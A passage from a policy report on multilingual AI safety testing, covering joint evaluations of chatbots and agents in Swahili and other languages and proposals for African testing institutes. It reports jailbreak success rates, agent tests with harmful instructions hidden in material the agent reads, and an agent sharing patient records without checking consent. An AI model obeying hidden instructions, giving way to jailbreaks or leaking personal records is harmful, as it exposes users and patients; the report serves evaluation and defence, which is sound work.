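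The full English set had 699 prompts, made up of 251 attempts to get round a model's safeguards, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly with software, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model judged the responses, then people did, and the human verdict counted if the two differed. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm, so a model could pass without refusing.

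On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The models did worst on prompts that tried to get round their safeguards. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, only about half of at least one model's responses to these prompts were acceptable.

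Swahili is usually classed as a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech for training and testing AI systems. Japanese and Korean are not low-resource, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain why safeguards work less well in some languages. In the Japanese institute's tests, attempts to get round one model's safeguards succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 per cent for one model and about 14 per cent for the other.

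The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category of harm when tested in Swahili. A Kenyan ministry's choice of model could therefore matter more than the general gap between English and Swahili, but the ministry would need Swahili results to choose well.

Kenyan evaluators found responses that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. When one prompt asked what to do after someone had hacked an online tax account, the model explained how to view tax transactions. Some responses gave part of the harmful information along with a warning. The automated judge also made mistakes, such as missing a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). The evaluators gave examples of these faults but no rates, so it is unclear how common they were.

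Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative. They tested only two models, based the results on one run per language and had few annotators for most languages. Some prompts, such as those about Japanese media figures, also did not carry over well to other settings. According to the Japanese institute, annotators could see the automated verdicts while making their own, which may have made the two agree more often.

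### How an average can hide a failure

The French results show that an overall score can hide differences between languages. The average gap between French and English was only about 1 per cent for both models, because two larger differences largely cancelled out. The models did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French on one set of privacy questions, and 8 to 10 points better in English at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards.

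An average across languages can hide a failure, as with the English and Swahili questions in the previous section. In another invented example, evaluators give a model the same number of prompts in each of ten languages. It responds safely 98 per cent of the time in nine of them and 70 per cent of the time in Swahili. The average is (9 × 98 + 70) / 10, or 95.2 per cent, which looks like a good result. But Swahili speakers receive an unsafe response 30 per cent of the time, 15 times as often as speakers of the other nine languages.

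Weighting the average by the number of users would hide the failure even more. If 1 per cent of the prompts were in Swahili and the rest in the other nine languages, the average would be 97.7 per cent.

Evaluators who scored each language separately would need few prompts to find a failure this large. With 100 Swahili prompts, a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so it is easy to distinguish from 98 per cent. Finding people who can score the answers is usually harder than getting enough prompts.

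### AI agents in Swahili

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents and involved the same nine members. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 fraud and leakage tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The agents ran on two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open one, and used simulated tools so they could do no real damage.

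An agent passed a task if it behaved safely, for instance by refusing a harmful request or completing a harmless one without leaking anything. Across the nine languages, the larger model passed about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These rates are far below those for conversation in the second exercise, although that exercise used different models and tasks.

In Swahili, the larger model passed 51 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one 20 per cent. Their combined rate of 35 per cent was close to the average for all languages and slightly below the English rate of about 40 per cent. With so few tasks and one run per model, that gap could easily be due to chance.

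The results by type of task are less reassuring. The table shows pass rates averaged across the two models, using the Japanese team's figures for English and the Kenyan team's for Swahili.

| Type of task | Tasks per model | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 93 | 41 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Harmless request, with a harmful instruction hidden in material the agent reads | 38 | 37 per cent | 55 per cent |
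| Harmless request that is unclear or easy to handle unsafely | 25 | 48 per cent | 50 per cent |
| All tasks | 156 | About 40 per cent | 35 per cent |

When a user openly asked for something harmful, the agents behaved safely almost twice as often in English as in Swahili. They scored better in Swahili on tasks with hidden instructions, which offset much of this difference. But an agent passes these tasks by ignoring the hidden instruction, and it may ignore an instruction because it didn't understand it. The higher score therefore does not necessarily mean better safeguards. Different people scored the two languages, and some may have been stricter than others.

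The Korean institute's evidence is stronger because it compared results for the same tasks in Korean and English. In 50 cases the agents behaved safely only in English, and in 9 cases only in Korean.

Fluency in Swahili did not reliably indicate safe behaviour. Kenyan annotators could understand every response from both models, and the larger model always replied in Swahili. But it sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed.

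The automated judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on about 40 per cent of the Swahili tasks, compared with about 50 per cent expected from random verdicts. In the second exercise, disagreement was at most 5 per cent in four languages, including Swahili. Agents' actions are harder to judge than single answers, and the judging models may have been different. The organisers had also moved the automated verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet, so the annotators were less likely to copy the software's mistakes.

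Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the members tested the two Indian languages without involving an Indian institution. Singapore supplied the speakers, but nobody from India's planned institute helped decide what counted as safe.

### What Kenya contributed

In the second exercise, Kenyan evaluators scored the Swahili responses and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they translated the tasks into Swahili, scored the results, helped analyse records of the cyber tests, and wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. The new tasks covered subjects such as phishing and impersonation and made up about one in eight of the fraud tasks. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya was one of only two members outside the lead institutes to contribute new tasks. Kenya's fraud tasks are the clearest known case of the Network using something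 that Kenya wrote.

Both write-ups credit Angela Kinuthia, Stephanie Kasaon, Michael Michie and Jean Wangari, and attribute the Swahili analysis to "Kenya AISI". Kenya therefore has more evaluation capacity than its government's public record suggests. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya AISI has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, though no budget or founding document for it is publicly known. They found no dedicated computing resources and no record that the team had run a model in any of the three exercises. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides.

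Money may not be why Kenya did not run models in these exercises, because Canada did not run any either, as far as the records show. The members may have divided the work according to what each did best. But if Kenya wanted to repeat the agent tests on a newer model, it would need computing power and access to the model, and Adan and colleagues found no documented right for it to reuse the tests. The second exercise would be easier to repeat because its prompts are public, and the Kenyan team could try them on any open-weight model it could afford to run.

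### Other tests in African languages

African researchers have covered many more languages than the Network has. Adan and colleagues review several projects by Masakhane, a pan-African research community. Its AfroBench study (2025) combined 22 existing data sets to test models on 15 kinds of task in 64 African languages. IrokoBench (2025) used three sets of questions that people translated into 17 languages. An earlier project, Uhura, translated science questions and a test of truthfulness into six languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

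These benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, which matters for safety when people use a model for medical or legal advice, but they would not show whether the model refuses to help with fraud. Many AfroBench tasks were also first written in English, so a low score could mean that the model is weak in the language or that the adapted question doesn't suit the language. Human translation reduces this problem in IrokoBench but doesn't remove it.

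A Kenyan team from Qhala argued that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, relied too heavily on expert opinion, gave too little attention to tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. The team proposed a test based on clinical guidelines instead, drawing on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization documents. It did not run any models, so its paper gives good reasons to doubt that HealthBench scores apply in Kenya but cannot show how inaccurate they are there.

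A study of pregnancy scans had more hopeful results for using AI in a new setting. Researchers in Barcelona trained an AI system on Spanish ultrasound images, then tried it on images from 120 patients in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. After they adapted the system with images from a few local patients, it scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A small amount of local data can therefore help a lot, at least for a narrow task with a clear right answer. The researchers did not test whether the system improved patients' care.

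None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues reviewed had documented access to models before release, though the projects' results could still influence whether a ministry buys a model.

### The UN Panel's findings

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created in 2025, has reached a similar view. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, though none from Kenya. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English. It adds that safeguards may not fit the way people misuse AI locally, and gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages.

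The experts also found that evidence about AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the facilities for developing and evaluating models cover only a small fraction of them. The Panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages now have the social and digital foundations to be meaningfully included in AI systems, so evaluators could reasonably cover many more languages than they do.

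The Panel stresses that a health tool's success depends on the services around it. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients who needed treatment got it. An equally accurate tool would have done less good where patients couldn't get treatment after a positive result.

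According to Orembo, the Panel reported that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides and confused categories of disease. She does not name the system or the language, or say how often this happened, so the example shows only that such errors are possible. She also reports that the Panel considers AI systems least predictable in low-resource environments.

The UN (2026) released the Panel's report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The Network's results broadly agree with the Panel on low-resource languages, but the pattern is less regular than its summary suggests. English did worse on privacy, and the Korean and Japanese results were sometimes as poor as the Swahili ones.

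### When English results may be enough

The models in the second exercise date from 2024, and developers have released several generations since. It is plausible that newer models have narrowed the gap, because the Korean institute found that larger models were usually safer agents than smaller ones. As of October 2026, however, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise that could confirm this.

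In the third exercise, the larger model was safer than the smaller one in every language, but its advantage was greatest in English, and only the larger model was generally safer in English than in other languages. Better models could therefore become safer in Swahili while the gap between their safety in Swahili and in English widens. Evaluators could check this by repeating the second exercise with current models, ideally with some new prompts, because developers may since have trained on the public ones.

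Some dangers depend little on the user's language. If the British institute finds that a model can break into a company's network, the finding matters just as much in Nairobi, because the attacker can give instructions in English and the target's software is much the same. Any government can therefore treat a dangerous capability found in an English test as a warning. A model's refusals in English are weaker evidence that it is safe in other languages, because the joint exercises found that refusals vary with language.

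Fraud is somewhere in between. A model's ability to plan a scam may not change much from one language to another, but the scam only works if the victim finds the message convincing. An English test could overstate the danger to Swahili speakers if the model writes poor Swahili, and understate it if the model refuses less often in Swahili.

### What translation can fix

The obvious first step is to translate an existing test. Native speakers who check the translation and score the responses can find missing refusals, nonsense and answers in the wrong language. But translation takes more work than it seems. For the agent exercise, the members had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and the result was then of little use for judging the agent's safety.

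Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. Evaluators need local experts to do this. A Kenyan fraud investigator would know which mobile-money scams people fall for, and a pharmacist would know which medicines clinics stock and what patients call them.

Local experts also have to decide what counts as a good answer. In the agent exercise, annotators were unsure whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. That depends partly on a country's law and medical practice. Kenyan annotators treated replies that mixed Swahili and English as a fault. This makes sense for official instructions, but perhaps less for a chat with someone in Nairobi, where many people mix the two.

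Even good safety tests in local languages have limits. *Southeast Asian Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (*SEA-HELM*, 2025) introduces a benchmark for Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Its developers say passing its safety tests is "necessary but not sufficient", because nobody can list every unsafe response that might occur in real use.

Suppose a Kenyan clinic used a model to translate instructions for patients. A translated test could catch the model mistranslating an antibiotic's name as an insecticide if the test included that drug, and a local pharmacist could make sure it did. But even then, the test wouldn't show whether a busy nurse notices the wrong word, what the patient does with the instructions, or how staff manage when the internet connection fails.

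To find out, researchers would have to run a field trial. They could introduce the tool in randomly chosen clinics and compare treatment errors there with those in similar clinics without it. They would need ethics committee approval, staff to follow up patients and a way to stop the trial if the tool caused harm. Singapore can run a Swahili test on its own platform, but a field trial would need the cooperation of Kenya's health authorities and the clinics.

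## Proposals for wider participation and what each would change

A field trial in Kenyan clinics would need people who know both the clinics and how to test a model, and few developing countries have a public body whose staff know both. To change this, governments and researchers have suggested opening the Network to more countries, founding national institutes, sharing one institute across Africa, training people through the UN, and making agreements with AI developers.

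### Opening the Network

The Network's members could begin by publishing rules for joining, which the founding texts lack. This would take little more than a few meetings. A government such as Nigeria's or Chile's would then know what it had to do to join, and the members would have to give a reason if they turned it away.

Which countries benefit would depend on the membership rules. The two tiers IAPS proposed would keep most developing countries in the lower tier until they could pay for an institute. A rule based on contributions could instead require each member to name a responsible office, assign two people to every joint test, and write or check test material in at least one language. Kenya would qualify on its record in the joint exercises. Nigeria could probably qualify within a year, since it has millions of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba speakers to draw on.

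Observer seats would be a smaller step. Wiaterek and colleagues want an African expert group to attend international AI safety forums on behalf of the whole continent, and call such engagement "low-cost yet high-reward". Observers could comment on draft methods without seeing sensitive results, which would address most of the concern about leaks, but they would learn little about testing from listening to others discuss it.

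Paid secondments would teach them more. An engineer from Accra could spend a year at the British or Singaporean institute, running tests alongside its staff. If each secondment cost $150,000 (an invented figure), ten would cost $1.5 million a year. The host might keep its most sensitive work from visitors, and some visitors would take better-paid jobs and stay abroad. A contract could require them to return home for two years, but they would need jobs there, so secondments would help most where a government already had a small team.

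### National institutes

Kenya's ICT ministry has proposed such a team in its draft policy on AI and emerging technologies. The Kenya AI Safety Institute (KAISI) would be an independent technical centre that tests models, deliberately tries to make them misbehave, compares them on benchmarks and tracks incidents, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. The ministry took public comments on the draft from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026). Those dates are hard to reconcile with the ministry official's statement in September that public participation had yet to begin, unless he meant a further round on a revised text.

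With its own institute, Kenya could choose what to test. The draft covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in Kenya, and it would require impact assessments and independent audits for high-risk systems. KAISI could therefore examine both the Nairobi lender in the earlier example and the model behind its decisions. A market trader refused a loan would probably care more about the rights in the draft than about any benchmark. Techpoint Africa reports that, under the draft, publishing how a system works would not replace a person's right to an explanation, a human review and a remedy.

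No cost for KAISI is publicly known. The government estimated that its whole AI strategy would need about 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, but the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated allocation for it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026). A KAISI test team with $5 million a year would take only about 2 per cent of the strategy's average annual cost, but the strategy itself has no clear source of money.

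The legal basis is also uncertain. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, would create an AI commissioner, whose office might overlap with the bodies in the ministry's draft. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that in early December a Senate committee recommended that the Senate drop the bill and wait for the national policy. Dropping the bill could prevent Kenya from having two rival overseers. But a policy alone normally gives an institute no power to make a company hand over a model or open its files, so KAISI would probably start with the same voluntary access as institutes elsewhere.

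The Kenyan team that scored the Swahili tests could staff KAISI, though it is unclear whether KAISI would take that team over.

Other governments may want a national institute for different purposes. Namibia opened one on 23 September 2026, with centres for data sets, research, software and start-ups, but none for safety testing. The data sets could help evaluators, because languages such as Oshiwambo and Otjiherero are almost absent from AI training data, according to iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*. The institute is meant to connect existing bodies, including a national AI council, a university accelerator and a private AI institute, but its budget and staff numbers are not public. Namibia has about three million people, so a separate testing institute would compete with all of these bodies for the same few specialists.

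### A shared African institute

Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could support a sophisticated evaluation institute and proposes a single one that would work through the African Union. Wiaterek and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2025. They would start with a temporary working group, which existing African experts could form at once, and then set up a permanent task force to check that AI models in use on the continent met its safety standards. Countries could meanwhile develop national units, and the task force would gradually become a forum where those units compared their work.

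*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* contains the most detailed plan. It proposes an institute that would test models developed in Africa, study risks across the region and set up local teams for particular problems, such as misinformation. The institute would also try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. None of the three proposals includes a budget.

The three proposals share some contributors. Abungu and Wiaterek helped to write two of them. Stephanie Kasaon, one of the Kenyan evaluators in the Network's joint tests, co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* and commented on the paper by Wiaterek and colleagues. This overlap makes the proposals weaker evidence of broad support, but it also suggests that African specialists are few, which is one of the better arguments for pooling them.

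The proposals differ on who should be in charge. Wiaterek and colleagues chose the Africa AI Council, started by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. The council's main purpose is to build an African AI industry, and they expect it to avoid heavy regulation. A testing body inside it might be pressured to treat local start-ups leniently. The African Union has 55 member states, and its continental strategy already provides for an annual conference on AI safety and security, but it would need more governments to agree, and some might not want an institute that examined their own systems.

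*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes benchmarks in more than 25 African languages and a system to monitor social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation. A government could misuse the monitoring system to search messages for criticism. The paper itself says that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and it describes fears that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe will misuse facial recognition. An institute could produce the benchmarks without running the monitoring system.

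A shared institute might also make it easier for African countries to join the Network. Germany and Italy take part through the EU's seat, while France also has its own. An African institute could ask for a similar shared seat, and Kenya could keep its own. This would give more than 50 governments a representative while adding only one member. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* adds that African states could negotiate collectively with technology companies. Developers would find a joint request for access harder to ignore than one from a small country such as Lesotho.

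The University of Cape Town could host a shared institute. In September 2025 it opened an African hub on AI safety, with a three-year programme of research, training and policy work. British and Canadian officials spoke at the opening, and the hub is one of 13 laboratories in an international development programme, according to ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025). The university also offers African governments rapid research and supports their delegations in international talks, according to its *Policy & Governance Work*. However, it has no mandate from African governments, and the hub's current programme ends in 2028.

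On 27 October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority, ESWASA, and an organisation called AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. They plan a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. They also want to train auditors and regulators, and will host a summit on regional cooperation in July 2027, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. The centre will focus on modernising ESWASA before it offers much to others, and will certify AI systems only if it can first develop valid methods and secure qualified staff and accreditation.

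That caution is sensible. The centre's standards will include ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier. A company could meet it and still sell a model that gave bad advice in siSwati, so the planned laboratory matters more for safety than the certificates do. AICE Africa is also helping to build an AI platform for ESWASA's own work, and somebody else should assess that platform.

Kenya has been preparing a declaration on AI safety with Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries. Thigo presented it in September 2026 as part of an effort to lead on AI safety in Africa, with a focus on children. According to Capital FM, he said discussions had gained momentum after a session between Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France at a summit in Nairobi. The announcement did not mention money or a shared institute.

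Four days later, Ruto and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, both signed the leaders' statement on frontier models described earlier. The declaration is probably a separate text, because Britain did not sign the leaders' statement and the proposals reported by Radio Generation do not mention children. If the declaration led to a joint programme, child safety would be a good subject for an African institute. Testing whether chatbots respond safely to children in Swahili, Amharic or Hausa would need local knowledge but little computing.

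### What pooling saves and what it loses

Suppose a basic testing team costs $5 million a year, about half of what most existing institutes were thought to spend in 2024. Fifty-four national teams would cost $270 million a year, compared with $5 million for one shared team. In both cases, evaluators would still have to test some systems where people use them, and the table assumes that each local trial costs $200,000.

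| Arrangement | Test teams | Local trials | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 national teams, one trial in each country | $270 million | $10.8 million | $280.8 million |
| One shared team, ten trials | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| One shared team, one trial in each country | $5 million | $10.8 million | $15.8 million |
| Five national teams, one trial in each of their countries | $25 million | $1 million | $26 million |

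Under the cheapest option, ten trials a year, a country would wait more than five years for its turn, and developers would release several generations of models in that time. A yearly trial in every country would remove the wait and still cost less than 6 per cent as much as 54 national teams.

But no one expects 54 governments to found test teams, so the saving of $265 million is mostly hypothetical. More realistically, five richer or more interested governments would set up their own teams and the other 49 would have none. A shared team with a trial in every country would cost $10 million less than those five teams and cover all 54 countries. However, it would do less work than five separate teams and would have to decide which problems come first.

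Divided equally among 54 countries, $15.8 million comes to about $293,000 each, less than the cost of one employee at an established institute under the earlier estimate. Even so, getting all 54 governments to pay every year would be hard, because a government that paid nothing would still benefit from any results the institute published. If only ten paid, each would owe $1.58 million, and the institute might soon turn to foreign donors.

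Pooling would also lose some local knowledge. A team in Cape Town can hire Swahili speakers, but it is less likely to know which mobile-money scam is spreading in Kisumu this month or what records a market trader keeps. The team would also have to choose which languages to cover. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* warns that companies may create new hierarchies if they support only the most profitable African languages. An institute with benchmarks in 25 languages could have a similar effect, because it would certainly include Swahili but leave out many smaller languages.

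Governments would also lose some control. If Kenya urgently needed a system tested before buying it for its hospitals, it might have to wait while the shared institute finished work for Nigeria. To audit a lender, the institute would need personal records that national law may not allow it to take abroad. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* counts 36 African countries with data protection laws. Some of their regulators could help by inspecting records within the country and passing on only the results.

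The work could be divided along those lines. The shared team would keep the computers, test models and train people, while a few staff at each country's data protection authority or health ministry would choose the local cases and run the trials. Three people in each country at $60,000 apiece would add about $9.7 million, for a total of $25.5 million, slightly less than the cost of five national teams and their trials. National governments would keep control of sensitive files and could act on the findings under their own laws.

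Countries can sometimes share tests without sharing an institute. SEA-HELM, the Southeast Asian benchmark, covers five languages spoken in several countries. African teams could agree on a common set of prompts and scoring rules, translate them separately and publish the results. This would be much cheaper than any arrangement in the table, but someone would still have to update the prompts and pay for the computing.

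### Training and money through the UN

A government can take part in most UN programmes without having its own laboratory or being invited by the Network. AI centres from four continents launched the UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened there. Muliaro Wafula, the head of JKUAT's AI centre, signed the new network's cooperation framework on behalf of the university and Thigo's office. According to JKUAT, members plan to cooperate on training, data sets, shared computing and policy advice for national AI centres.

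China probably sees this network, like WAICO's promises of training, as part of its own AI diplomacy. Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) uses a different name, the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, but the date, city and description match. Nineteen countries and organisations signed after nearly two years of preparation, and a Chinese diplomat called the launch an important milestone for the Global South.

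The members rely on contributions in kind from universities, governments, companies and development agencies. Shared computing would be useful to the Kenyan evaluators, who have relied on Singapore's platform, but it would not cover the pay of the staff who run the tests. JKUAT's account also covers responsible AI but not model evaluation, so the Kenyan centre might have to ask specifically for training in evaluation.

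Plans for a UN fund have advanced more slowly. The Secretary-General's advisory body recommended a Global Fund on AI, but in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took this advice into account. In July 2025 he reported on how voluntary financing might help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's commitments, lists the related milestone as "Completed", but the milestone was the report, which did not create a fund.

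At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). It is unclear how much, if any, governments have since pledged. The UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023, is smaller and has a broader purpose. Its plans for 2026 include support for the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, as well as digital public infrastructure and open-source software (Digital Cooperation Fund, 2026).

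If the $3 billion arrived and the UN divided it equally among the roughly 130 developing countries, each would receive about $23 million. That would pay for the hypothetical $5 million test team for more than four years if the country spent none of it on schools, data or computers. Few governments would make that choice, and most would have good reasons not to. Donors could instead set aside 1 per cent of the fund, or $30 million, for testing, which would pay for a shared African team and a yearly trial in every country for almost two years.

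Donors can stop giving voluntary money, as USAID did, so a multi-year commitment from several governments would be safer than a large pledge from one. The UN route would also do little to change who writes test methods. It could teach an engineer in Lusaka to run the Network's tests, but she would still have no say in designing them.

### Agreements with developers

A government can also deal directly with the companies that build the models. Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in New York on 22 September 2026, after talks that Thigo opened in June. iAfrica (2026) reports that the declaration covers skills, research, public services, and AI safety and evaluation. According to KBC, the two sides plan to develop projects with Kenyan institutions, test applications and expand those that succeed. They announced no funding, computing, tools or timetable.

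Such an agreement could give Kenya a developer's permission to test closed models before their release, which the other routes mostly would not. The declaration contains no public promise of this permission, but it gives Kenyan officials someone to ask. Elizabeth Kelly, who signed for Anthropic, directed the US AI Safety Institute when the Network was founded, so she knows what an evaluator needs.

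Anthropic would have a conflict of interest, because it would be helping to train people who might later judge its products. If its staff teach Kenyan evaluators how to test a model, the evaluators will probably learn to look for the problems Anthropic already looks for. They may also come to depend on its free computing or hope for a job there. If they find that the company's model gives dangerous advice in Swahili, they will know that they could lose their access by publishing the result. This could affect what they write even if the company never threatens anyone.

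The bias could also work against the company. Evaluators trained on Anthropic's model Claude would know how to get the best performance from it and might get less from a rival's model. Claude would then look more useful than its competitors in a test of medical advice, but more dangerous in a test of cyberattacks. An institute that compared models from several companies would need evaluators who knew each model equally well.

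In the same month, Anthropic reported that someone in Kenya had used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50 before the 2027 election. Some praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The company found no sign of government involvement and concluded that the posts had not reached genuine users. iAfrica argues that the declaration should help Kenya develop this kind of detection. Anthropic published this awkward finding around the time it was completing an agreement with the government, which counts in its favour. But disclosing a customer's behaviour is a weaker test of openness than disclosing a serious fault in the model, and Kenyan evaluators could not check the finding without access to the company's records.

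Supporters of such agreements can point out that even the British and American institutes depend on developers' permission, and that waiting for perfect independence would leave Kenya with no access at all. Kenya is also dealing with many companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, so it need not depend on one. Having several sponsors makes it easier to criticise any one of them, but it does not help much with problems they all share, such as poor safety in African languages.

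Kenya could reduce the conflict of interest through the terms of each project. Its evaluators could write their own prompts and keep them secret from the developer whose models they test. They could also have a written right to publish their results after giving the developer, say, 30 days to fix a dangerous flaw. Colleagues trained elsewhere could lead the tests instead of people the developer trained. The developer could pay into a fund that a university or the UN managed, so that it could not cut off an evaluator's salary after a bad result.

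iAfrica calls the present arrangement a reasonable interim position and notes that KAISI, once it exists, might supervise agreements like this one. A small pilot would show whether the safety part of the declaration has any substance. For example, Anthropic could let the Kenyan team test an unreleased model with a few hundred Swahili prompts of the team's choosing, and the team could publish the score whatever it was.
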